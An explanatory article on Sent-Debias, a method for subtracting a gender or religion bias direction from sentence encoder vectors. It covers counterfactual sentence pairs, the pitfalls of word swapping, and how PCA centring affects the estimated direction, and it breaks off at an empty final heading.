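# Sent-Debias: removing a bias direction from sentence representations, its assumptions and its failures

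## Sentence representations and the idea of subtracting bias

Sent-Debias is a method for reducing social bias, such as gender or religious stereotypes, in the numerical representations that a language model produces for sentences. It comes from *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) by Liang, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. For gender, the method finds the direction in which sentences about men differ from otherwise identical sentences about women. It then subtracts that direction from each sentence's representation before any later program uses it, leaving the model itself unchanged. Hard-Debias, a 2016 method, had already applied the same idea to single words.

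### From a sentence to a vector

An encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). Liang and colleagues used two, BERT and ELMo. BERT, which Google released in 2018, splits text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, where each token's vector takes in information from all the others. In the smaller of BERT's two main versions, each token's final vector has 768 numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained the network on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides.

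ELMo, which is slightly older, combines two language models, one predicting each word from those before it and the other from those after it. It computes each word's vector from the entire sentence, as Peters, Neumann and colleagues explain in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). Earlier methods, such as word2vec and GloVe, give "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

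Both encoders give one vector per token, but many applications need one for the whole sentence. Users of BERT commonly either take the vector of a special marker that BERT places in front of every input (the first-token vector) or average the vectors of all tokens. Neither works especially well on a model that has only been pretrained. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the first-token vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning". *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) measured how well the similarity of two sentence vectors tracked human ratings of how similar the sentences were. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match in rank order, the first-token vector scored 29.19, the average over tokens 54.81, and an average of older GloVe vectors 61.32.

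This bears on Sent-Debias, because for BERT Liang and colleagues used the model's "pooled output", a vector computed from the first token. Their results on BERT without fine-tuning therefore concern a representation that probably captures sentence meaning rather poorly. (For ELMo they averaged over tokens when looking for the gender direction.)

Fine-tuning means further training a pretrained model on data for one task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The user adds a small output layer and trains it together with all of the network's parameters. This takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues say that any result in their paper can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware, or in a few hours on a graphics processor. With ELMo, users normally freeze the network and feed its vectors into a separate task model. Fine-tuning,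 by contrast, changes BERT's vectors, so Liang and colleagues had to estimate the bias direction again each time they fine-tuned the encoder.

### Dot product, cosine and projection

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The projection of a vector onto a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. Subtracting a direction from a vector means removing this part.

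Take a toy sentence vector $h = (2, 1)$ and a toy gender direction $g = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Their dot product is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Since $h$ has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, the cosine is about 0.89, so this sentence points strongly along the gender direction. Its projection is $2g = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting that leaves

$$\hat{h} = h - (h \cdot g)\,g = (0.8, -0.6).$$

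The dot product of the new vector with $g$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so the new vector has no component along the gender direction. The component perpendicular to $g$ is unchanged. In two dimensions this is a drastic change because it leaves only a line, but in BERT's 768 dimensions it removes one dimension and leaves 767.

### How stereotypes enter the vectors

These vectors acquire gender associations from the statistics of the training text, and GloVe is the clearest example. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) describes the algorithm's two stages. It first counts how often each word occurs near each other word, giving less weight to rare combinations. It then adjusts the vectors until the dot product for any two words, plus a constant for each, comes close to the logarithm of their count. Words that occur near similar words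 end up with similar vectors, so if the texts use "nurse" in much the same contexts as "she", the vectors will reflect that. Because the vectors depend so directly on the text, Brunet and colleagues could estimate how much removing any single document from the corpus would change a bias score.

Counting pairs of words would give a misleading picture. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave the expected gender unstated. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female", because it depends on all the contexts in which the word appears, and the phrase "male nurse" is a small part of these.

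They then took word2vec vectors trained on Google News and projected the names of occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist fell at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege at the "he" end. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' judgements of how stereotyped each occupation is. GloVe vectors trained on web pages gave much the same ordering (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern is not specific to one corpus or algorithm.

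Some of the associations the vectors absorb are true of the labour market. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupations with official British employment figures and found a correlation of 0.57. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that, in every decade studied, the gender associations of occupations in the vectors correlated with women's actual share of the jobs.

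An association that is accurate on average can still do harm when a program applies it to an individual. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching the web for a computer science doctoral student and finding two pages that are identical except that one names John and the other Mary. In word vectors, computing terms are closer to male names, so a search engine relying on them would rank John's page higher.

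Those studies concern single words and mostly show correlations. More direct evidence now suggests that the training text is responsible for bias in whole language models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that measured bias grew steadily as small language models were trained from scratch. When a gender-flipped copy of every sentence with a gendered word was added to the corpus, making it about 59% larger, bias no longer grew steadily. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the effect came from balancing the text rather than enlarging it.

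### Hard-Debias, the method for single words

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed Hard-Debias, a method for removing bias from word vectors after training. It starts with defining pairs, which are pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in gender. They used ten, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. A single pair would be too noisy because a word like "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and can refer to humanity in general. They took the difference between the two vectors in each pair and applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction accounted for most of the variation across the ten differences, and they used it as the gender direction $g$. The method also allows for several perpendicular directions, which together form a bias subspace.

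The neutralize step applies to words that should carry no gender, such as "nurse" or "shoes". It subtracts each word's projection onto $g$, as in the example above, and rescales the result to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother", keep their gender component. A person or a classifier must therefore first sort the vocabulary into neutral and gendered words.

Neutralizing alone does not guarantee equal distances. A neutral word such as "babysit" might still sit closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because the two differ in more than gender: people also speak of grandfathering a regulation. The equalize step removes these other differences. For a pair with mean $\mu$, let $\nu$ be the part of the mean perpendicular to $g$, and let the subscript $g$ mark the part along $g$. Each word $w$ of the pair then becomes

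$$w' = \nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_g - \mu_g}{\|w_g - \mu_g\|}.$$

Both words now have the same perpendicular part $\nu$, and their components along $g$ are equal in size and opposite in sign. (The square root only makes each vector's length 1.) The two words differ only along $g$, where "babysit" no longer has a component, so it is equally distant from both.

Subtracting $\mu_g$ is necessary. In the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of zero, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse", and rescaling them without centring would have given the two words identical vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the equalize step erases the verb sense of "grandfather" along with the bias, and they offer a softer variant for applications that need such distinctions.

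### From words to sentences

Liang and colleagues wanted something similar for sentence encoders that would work after training. Their first reason was the computation that retraining requires. They argued that word vectors can be retrained in a few hours on one machine, whereas the best sentence encoders had needed hundreds of machines for several weeks, which nobody could repeat whenever a new bias came to light. This claim is too strong for BERT. Devlin and colleagues report that pretraining took four days, on 16 TPU chips for the smaller model and 64 for the larger. The argument still holds, because even four days on such hardware is a lot of computation for each newly discovered bias when the alternative is one subtraction per sentence.

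The other obstacle was the unlimited number of possible sentences. One can go through a finite vocabulary and mark the words that should be neutral, but no list could cover every sentence. A gender direction derived from encoding the word "she" alone would also not obviously hold for every sentence containing that word.

Sent-Debias has four steps. The user first lists words that mark the group attribute, in pairs such as "man" and "woman" or, for religion, in triples such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue". The method then finds real sentences containing these words and swaps in the counterparts, producing counterfactual sentences that differ only in the group word. Next, the encoder converts all of these sentences into vectors, and principal component analysis extracts the bias direction or subspace from them. Finally, the method takes each new sentence vector and subtracts its projection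 onto that subspace. This is the neutralize step of Hard-Debias without the rescaling. Liang and colleagues dropped the equalize step because one can never collect all the sentences in which "man" and "woman" appear. They explicitly hypothesize that, for a given attribute, one bias subspace holds across all possible sentences, and the whole method depends on this.

BERT and ELMo are old models by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use Sent-Debias, mainly as a baseline for new methods. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package for fairness research that includes a ready-made version. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among twelve existing methods compared with a new one on BERT, but leaves it out of the comparisons on GPT-2 and Llama-2. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data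 Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline for both BERT and GPT-2. That paper also argues that encoders still matter because translation and summarisation models often contain one, and systems that retrieve documents before generating an answer commonly rely on encoder vectors.

Researchers have also applied the subtraction to newer models. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) calls Sent-Debias "widely used" and applies it to the last layer of Aya-expanse-8B, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) subtracts a bias subspace of four directions from the outputs of selected attention heads, the components inside the network that pass information between tokens. This leaves the rest of each head's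 output intact, whereas switching the head off would remove all of it. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) uses a gender subspace for measurement. It projects the vectors of profession words in a Dutch BERT onto the subspace to see how far an explicit cue, such as the pronoun "she", shifts them.

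## Making counterfactual sentence pairs

Sent-Debias derives its bias direction from example sentences, so faults in the examples carry over into the direction it subtracts. For gender, the ideal example is a pair of sentences that differ only in the gender of one person. Liang and colleagues produce such pairs automatically by swapping words from a list in ordinary text.

### The word lists

The gender list has ten pairs. Three consist of pronouns (he–she, his–her and himself–herself), two of family terms (son–daughter and father–mother) and four of general words for people (man–woman, boy–girl, guy–gal and male–female). The last is a pair of names, John–Mary. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used the same ten for single words. The religion list has six triples, one in each column of this table:

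| Adjective | Believers | Faith | Scripture | Building | Clergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jewish | jews | judaism | torah | synagogue | rabbi |
| christian | christians | christianity | bible | church | priest |
| muslim | muslims | islam | quran | mosque | imam |

Liang and colleagues require the words in each entry to have "an equivalent meaning except for the bias attribute". He–she comes close to this. Guy–gal is weaker, because "gal" is much rarer and more dated than "guy". Among the religious terms, "church" can mean a worldwide institution as well as a building, which is less true of "synagogue" or "mosque". The list also covers only three religions. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) describe this gap as common, and their own evaluation adds Buddhism and Hinduism. They also found other flaws in published lists, such as "nurse"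 as a word for women, or cow–bull as a gender pair in lists meant to describe people.

Counterfactual sentences are harder still to make for race. Liang and colleagues did not attempt it, but Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) needed a race list to compare five methods in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They used six triples, three of words for people (black–white–asian, black–caucasian–asian and african–caucasian–asian) and three of place names (africa–europe–asia, africa–america–asia and africa–america–china). Their appendix cites a source for the gender and religion lists but none for the race list.

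Place names differ in more than their racial associations. Replacing "china" with "africa" in a sentence about trade changes its subject from a country to a continent, so the two vectors will also differ in geography, politics and economics. The triple also puts "america" where other triples put "caucasian", "white" and "europe", as if Americans were white by definition. Colour words cause another problem, because swapping them without regard to context turns "a black car" into "a caucasian car". A direction estimated from such sentences may well capture some racial associations, but it probably captures many of these other differences too.

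### Finding sentences and swapping words

Liang and colleagues took their sentences from five collections of English text. They wanted variety because they assumed that one bias subspace holds for all sentences, and a narrow sample might capture only part of it.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (first 10%) | Wikipedia articles, formal | 24.0 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | written film reviews | 19.2 |
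| POM | spoken reviews from online videos | 16.0 |
| Reddit | forum posts on politics, electronics and relationships | 13.6 |
| MELD | dialogue from the television series *Friends* | 8.1 |

In one MELD sentence, a character speaks of the strength she wants "in the man I love", and the swapped copy replaces "man" with "woman". For religion, each sentence yields three versions. Liang and colleagues call the sentence without its group word a template. Since each listed word occurs in many sentences, ten word pairs yield thousands of sentence pairs. WikiText-2, the largest source, supplied 13,750 templates.

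A simpler approach is to put each word into a few fixed templates, such as "This is [word]" or "I am a [word]". Liang and colleagues compared this with using natural sentences, on BERT without fine-tuning. They measured bias with six gender tests from SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which scores how much more closely one set of sentences (about careers, say) is associated with men than with women. A score of zero means no measured association. The average absolute score was 0.354 before debiasing, 0.298 after debiasing with fixed templates and 0.256 after debiasing with natural sentences.

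Fixed templates alone therefore achieved more than half of the reduction. Natural sentences still did better, even though SEAT places words in fixed templates like "This is a [word]", which should have favoured the direction estimated from templates. The advantage is small, and Liang and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

### The two template experiments

Two further experiments tested whether more templates, or more varied ones, improve debiasing. Both used BERT fine-tuned on one of three tasks: SST-2 (is a film review positive?), QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). The outcome measure was the average magnitude of the six SEAT scores after debiasing.

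In the first experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the number of templates. They divided the 13,750 WikiText-2 templates into five parts of 2,750 and ran the method on every combination of parts, from one part to all five. For SST-2, the average score fell as they used more templates. For QNLI, it fell at first and soon levelled off, so the main benefit of more templates was that results varied less between combinations. For CoLA, scores also improved and became more stable.

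The second experiment held the number of templates at 1,080 and varied the number of sources from one to four, using Reddit, SST, POM and WikiText-2. With two sources, for example, each contributed 540 templates. As the number of sources increased, the average score again fell and the results became more stable.

The experiments' design produces some of the drop in variance, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks. There are ten ways to choose two parts out of five but only one way to choose all five, and a single result has no spread. Any two combinations of four parts share three of them, so they will give similar results whether or not the extra templates help. The same applies to the sources, with six ways to choose two but only one way to choose all four. The design does not produce the fall in the average in this way, and the second experiment is more convincing because it kept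 the number of templates constant. Still, Liang and colleagues report no test of whether chance could explain the trends, and they ran neither experiment for religion.

Later users have not always followed the advice to mix sources. Meade and colleagues took all their sentences for Sent-Debias from 2.5% of English Wikipedia.

### How a swap goes wrong

English masculine and feminine pronouns do not correspond one to one. "Her" matches "his" in "her coat" but "him" in "I saw her". Liang and colleagues' list includes his–her but not him–her, so a program that uses it turns "I saw her" into "I saw his" and never changes "him". Meade and colleagues used a longer list of 57 gender pairs that includes both, but a simple lookup cannot determine which one a sentence needs. The same list pairs "lady" with both "gentleman" and "lord".

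Software that labels each word's part of speech can help determine whether "her" should become "his" or "him". *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that uses these labels and correctly turns "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) uses the same approach.

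Some listed words have a second meaning unrelated to gender. *FairFlow* (2024) gives an example from a collection of online biographies, where swapping words turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters" degrees into "Spinster and Mistresses". Few of the ten pairs used by Liang and colleagues have this problem, but it is more common in longer lists. For instance, Meade and colleagues pair "dude" with "chick", which can also mean a young bird.

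Names are a more frequent problem. The only names on Liang and colleagues' word list are John and Mary, so other names stay the same when the pronouns around them change. A sentence about Elizabeth then refers to her as "he". The vectors for the original and changed sentences may differ partly because the changed one is odd, and that part of the difference is not gender bias.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues dealt with this by swapping names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from United States Social Security records and paired each male name with a female name that is similarly frequent and about as strongly tied to its gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have, while matching only on the tie to gender could pair the common James with the rare Sybil. They also needed software to recognise when a word like "Rose"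 or "Mark" is a name.

An easier option for Sent-Debias is to leave out sentences with proper names. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) mentions earlier work that did this. Discarding sentences is a serious drawback when the aim is to balance a whole training corpus, but Sent-Debias needs only a sample of good sentences.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a manual check of 500 sentences from a dictionary-based gender swap, of which 22 (4.4%) were incorrect. Most of the errors were mismatches between a name and a pronoun, such as a male baseball pitcher referred to as "she". The rate will vary with the word list and corpus, but it suggests that most simple gender swaps in English produce acceptable sentences.

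A swapped sentence can also be grammatical but false. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test set for gender bias in how models resolve pronouns, treats a swap as invalid if it contradicts common knowledge, for example by changing the gender of a historical figure, or if it otherwise alters the meaning. Liang and colleagues mention "she gave birth to me" as a sentence that should keep its gender information. Swapping its pronoun gives "he gave birth to me". The difference between the two sentences' vectors reflects a fact about childbirth as much as a stereotype. Liang and colleagues don't describe a step for removing such pairs.

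Scattered errors of this kind should matter little among thousands of pairs, but a systematic error could become part of the estimated direction. For example, changing every "her" to "his" repeats the same grammatical mistake throughout the data.

In many other languages, changing one word is not enough. *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) gives the example of Russian, where the verb has different endings in "he spoke" and "she spoke". Russian adjectives and nouns also change with gender, so a correct swap may require changes throughout the sentence. In Indonesian, the pronoun "dia" means both "he" and "she", so there is nothing to swap. Zhou and Lu tried Sent-Debias on several languages but avoided both problems by estimating the subspace from English Wikipedia. Liang and colleagues worked only in English and acknowledge that languages with grammatical gender need further work.

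### Context-aware swapping

Recent methods use large language models to produce better counterfactuals. Most of them are designed for training a model on swapped text, an alternative to Sent-Debias, but the sentences they produce could in principle be used for Sent-Debias too.

Görge and colleagues have a language model make the swap under explicit rules, with worked examples and a validation step. They report that this improves the factual and semantic correctness of the altered text. Parihar and colleagues' method, from February 2026, first swaps the gender words in the usual way, then uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase the result with more context. Next it generates several rephrasings of each sentence, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the uncertainty about that meaning in the smaller model that is to be debiased. It discards the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty.

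Training on the rephrased sentences seemed to work better than training on simple swaps. BERT preferred a meaningful completion to a meaningless one 78.67% of the time after training on the rephrased sentences, compared with 68.41% after training on simple swaps and 79.87% with no debiasing. This comparison does not isolate the effect of swap errors, because the rephrased text was also richer and filtered.

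Sent-Debias, however, needs pairs that differ only in gender, and free rephrasing can introduce other differences. If a language model adds a clause about the woman's office to only one sentence, the two vectors will differ in content as well as gender. It would be safer to have the model correct only pronouns and names, or rephrase the original before the swap.

### Sensitivity to the chosen words

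Liang and colleagues varied the sentences but never the ten word pairs. Studies of single-word vectors suggest that the pairs matter a lot. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020), Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson tested the same ten pairs, one at a time, on 320 profession names in the Google News vectors. For each pair, they used four published measures to calculate whether each profession leaned male or female and by how much. Two of the measures are equivalent when there is only one pair.

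One of the measures, RIPA, is the component of a word's vector along the difference between the two words of a pair. A projection step that used only that pair would remove this component. By this measure, "surgeon" leans male with she–he and female with woman–man. Only about a quarter of professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the pairs was 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 to 0.45 across the measures. Changing the pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation in 66% to 71% of cases.

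The pairs do have something in common, since Zhang and colleagues found that the differences between the words of each pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with about 0 for random words. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and removing one of two directions at that angle leaves about 87% of the other's length. This is a good reason to pool several pairs, as Sent-Debias does. The pooled direction is more stable than single pairs suggest, but a different selection of pairs could still shift it.

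Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, studied how researchers choose such words. They collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers and found that seven of the papers had reused sets from earlier work, as Sent-Debias did with its gender pairs. They then trained word vectors on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia and book reviews, repeating this on 20 random resamples of each corpus to see how stable the results were.

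With the ten gender pairs correctly matched, a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the *New York Times* vectors. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that "father" might be paired with "gal", no direction stood out, and the words at the two ends of the strongest one were less clearly male and female. Finding a gender direction therefore depends on careful matching. But shuffling pairs meant to capture social class, such as richest–poorest, produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the original pairs did, so a dominant direction doesn't prove that the pairs capture the intended concept.

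They also found that word sets with similar meanings are hard to separate. In artificial word sets from Wikipedia, the more alike two sets were, the less variation the main direction explained (a correlation of −0.67). They also scored how far apart the direction placed two sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, but two published lists of surnames, one for Black and one for white Americans, scored only 0.05, partly because names like Harris and Robinson appear on both.

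Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt these experiments and confirmed most of the results, including the effect of shuffling the gender pairs. The link between similarity and explained variation held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times* but was almost absent, or slightly reversed, in the book reviews.

All these measurements are of single-word vectors, but Antoniak and Mimno expect their results to extend to encoders like BERT. They cite earlier work on such encoders in which names and pronouns gave different bias subspaces, some of which reflected age more than gender. Liang and colleagues' list mixes pronouns with a pair of names. Meade and colleagues dropped the names and used far more pairs, but they also changed the corpus and how they computed sentence vectors, so we can't tell from their results how the choice of words alone affects Sent-Debias.

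## Estimating the bias direction from the pairs

The difference between the encoder's vectors for the two sentences in a counterfactual pair is one estimate of the gender direction. The estimates vary because swapping "he" for "she" changes a sentence about childbirth differently from one about the weather. Sent-Debias uses principal component analysis (PCA) to combine thousands of these estimates into one or a few directions. The result depends heavily on which average the user subtracts before PCA, and the formula in the Sent-Debias paper, taken literally, subtracts the wrong average.

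### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions along which a cloud of points is most spread out. A plot of people's heights against their arm spans, for example, is a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component runs along the cloud's length, and the second is perpendicular to it, along the cloud's width, where the points are much less spread out.

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the points after subtracting their average. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the dot product $z_i \cdot v$ gives the position of point $i$ along $v$, and the average of its square is the variance in that direction:

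$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i \cdot v)^2 = v^\top S\, v, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i z_i^\top.$$

The outer product $z_i z_i^\top$ is the matrix of all products of two entries of $z_i$. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The direction with the largest variance is the eigenvector of $S$ with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue equals the variance along that direction, and dividing it by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the component explains. The next components are the eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues.

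PCA determines an axis but not its sign, so it may return $g$ or $-g$. This makes no difference to Sent-Debias, because the projection $(h \cdot g)\,g$ is the same for both. The sign does matter when measuring whether a word leans male or female, so Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements Hard-Debias, compares the axis with the difference between the vectors of two chosen words and reverses it if their dot product is negative.

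### Centring each pair

Let $x_i$ be the vector of the male version of sentence $i$ and $y_i$ that of the female version. Write $m_i$ for their midpoint and $d_i = x_i - y_i$ for their difference, so that

$$x_i = m_i + \tfrac{1}{2}d_i, \qquad y_i = m_i - \tfrac{1}{2}d_i.$$

The midpoint holds what the two versions share, such as topic and style. Subtracting it leaves half the difference, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For $n$ pairs, the matrix that PCA analyses is then

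$$S_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d_i\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d_i\right)^\top = \frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top.$$

The factor in front changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. PCA on the centred pairs therefore returns the top eigenvectors of $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$. The first is the direction along which the sum of squared differences between the male and female versions is largest.

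*Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) formulates the word-level method for sets of any size, as groundwork for a non-linear version. It subtracts each set's mean from the word vectors in that set, then sums the outer products of the centred vectors to form a matrix $C$. The top eigenvectors of $C$ span the bias subspace. The paper shows that this is equivalent to PCA on the centred vectors. The same method applies to religion, where each set contains three versions of a sentence.

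Descriptions of the method do not always make the centring clear. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors. According to a comment in the source code of Responsibly, this is a mistake in the article, since the program that Bolukbasi and colleagues released centres each pair on its midpoint instead. The distinction matters because PCA software normally starts by subtracting the average of its input. If the input is the differences $d_i$, the software subtracts the average difference, which is what the pairs have in common, and leaves only how the pairs differ from one another. Centring each pair avoids this problem because it turns the pair into plus and minus $\frac{1}{2}d_i$, which already average to zero, so the software's own centring has no effect.

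### The formula in the Sent-Debias paper

Liang and colleagues put the vectors of all male sentences in one set and those of all female sentences in another. Their Equation 3 subtracts from each vector the mean of its own set, then applies PCA to all the results together. Their Algorithm 1 also subtracts a mean before PCA, presumably the set mean, since they define no other.

A small example shows the consequence. Suppose that sentence vectors have two entries, the first for topic and the second for gender, and that there are three pairs:

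| Topic | Male version | Female version | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Weather | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Cooking | (−4, 1) | (−4, −1) | (−4, 0) |

The average male vector is (0, 1) and the average female vector is (0, −1). Subtracting each group's average turns both groups into (4, 0), (0, 0) and (−4, 0). All the remaining variation is along the topic axis, so PCA returns (1, 0) as the "gender direction". Subtracting each pair's midpoint instead leaves three copies each of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns the gender axis (0, 1).

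The choice determines what the projection step removes. After subtracting the topic axis, every male sentence becomes (0, 1) and every female sentence (0, −1), so the vectors encode only gender and no longer distinguish sport from cooking. After subtracting the gender axis, the two versions of each sentence are identical and the topics remain distinct.

Real encoders do not keep topic and gender on separate axes, but the problem is general. Let $\bar d$ be the average difference, and let $\operatorname{Cov}(m)$ and $\operatorname{Cov}(d)$ be the covariance matrices of the midpoints and of the differences, which describe how each varies around its average. Working out the three possible kinds of centring gives:

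| Mean subtracted from each vector | Matrix that PCA analyses | Direction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Of its pair | $\frac{1}{4}\left(\bar d \bar d^\top + \operatorname{Cov}(d)\right)$ | gender |
| Of its group | $\operatorname{Cov}(m) + \frac{1}{4}\operatorname{Cov}(d)$ | topic |
| Of all sentences | $\operatorname{Cov}(m) + \frac{1}{4}\left(\bar d \bar d^\top + \operatorname{Cov}(d)\right)$ | topic |

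Group centring removes the average difference between male and female sentences. The top component could then line up with that difference only by coincidence, or because the individual differences happen to vary in length along the same direction. Subtracting one overall mean keeps the average difference but also includes the variation between topics. That variation is probably much larger than the average difference in a sample with sources as varied as Wikipedia and *Friends*, since swapping one word changes a sentence far less than replacing the whole sentence.

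Equation 3 may be only a slip in notation, since a program's code can differ from the formula printed in the paper, as happened with Hard-Debias. But anyone who implements Sent-Debias from the paper should centre each pair, or each triple, on its own mean.

### When the top component misses the average difference

Pair centring removes the topics, but it does not guarantee that PCA finds the average difference. The average of $d_i d_i^\top$ has two parts:

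$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top = \bar d \bar d^\top + \operatorname{Cov}(d).$$

The first part comes from the difference that all pairs share, and the second from how the pairs vary around it. PCA uses only the sum of the two, so if the differences vary widely along some other direction, PCA can return that direction instead of the shared one.

The top component can be perpendicular to the average difference. Suppose two pairs have differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and their covariance is a diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 4. Adding the outer product of the average with itself gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, whose top component is (0, 1). Removing that direction from the representations would leave male and female sentences exactly as far apart on average as before.

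Large variation causes this failure only if it is concentrated in particular directions. If the differences varied equally in every direction, $\operatorname{Cov}(d)$ would add the same amount to the variance along each axis, and the direction of the average difference would still have the largest variance. Sentence pairs could easily produce concentrated variation, for instance if many swaps create the same grammatical error, or if the encoder represents how expected a gender is in its context. Suppose "she" is expected in sentences about nursing and "he" in sentences about engineering. Going from the female to the male version then makes the nursing sentences more surprising and the engineering sentences less so. Along a direction that encodes surprise, the differences would be large but have opposite signs, so they would nearly cancel in the average.

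For single words, there seems to be little danger that the top component is perpendicular to the average difference. If the differences of the ten gender pairs have length 1 and the average cosine of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues found, the squared length of their mean is 0.55, while the variances along all axes sum to 1. At least 55% of the total then lies along the average difference, which leaves at most 45% for any perpendicular direction, too little to be the top component. The same may not hold for sentences, because their differences also depend on the context.

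The share of explained variance is a poor check on the first component. The Responsibly library raises an error if that component explains less than half of the variance, but in the example with two pairs, it explains 80% and is orthogonal to the average difference. A better check is to compute $d_i \cdot g$ for every pair. If $g$ is a consistent gender direction, nearly all of the products should have the same sign. In the example, they are 2 and −2.

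### Using the difference between group means

A simpler estimate avoids this failure. One averages the male vectors, averages the female vectors and takes the difference, which for paired sentences equals $\bar d$. Scaled to length 1, this gives the direction

$$g_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\bar x - \bar y}{\|\bar x - \bar y\|}.$$

No centring is needed, because subtraction cancels each pair's midpoint. Projecting out $g_{\text{mean}}$ makes the two group averages equal on the sentences used for the estimate. Equal averages also matter for linear erasure, which means preventing a linear classifier from recovering the group. Projecting out a PCA direction at an angle $\theta$ to the average difference leaves a gap of $\|\bar d\| \sin\theta$, which is 17% of the original gap at 10 degrees and half of it at 30 degrees.

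Responsibly offers a similar method as an alternative to PCA. It adds up the word vectors of each group, scales both sums to length 1 and takes the difference. Because of the scaling, the sums' original lengths don't affect the direction.

Means are also less sensitive than PCA to unusual pairs, because PCA squares the differences, so one that is twice as long counts four times as much. Suppose that 4.4% of the swaps are faulty, as in the manual check mentioned earlier, and that a faulty swap moves the vector three times as far as a correct one. The faulty pairs would then supply about 29% of the sum of squared lengths but only 12% of the sum of lengths. They would pull the top component towards them only if their differences shared a direction, but repeated errors, such as "his" where English needs "him", may well share one.

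PCA has an advantage when the differences cancel. In the nursing and engineering example, the average difference would contain almost none of the context-dependent surprise, which is arguably where the stereotype lies, but PCA could find that direction. The difference of means is therefore better for finding what distinguishes male from female sentences overall, while PCA is better for finding whatever a swap changes most, in either direction. The two estimates agree when the differences are nearly parallel, so it is sensible to compute both and check the angle between them.

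### How many directions to keep

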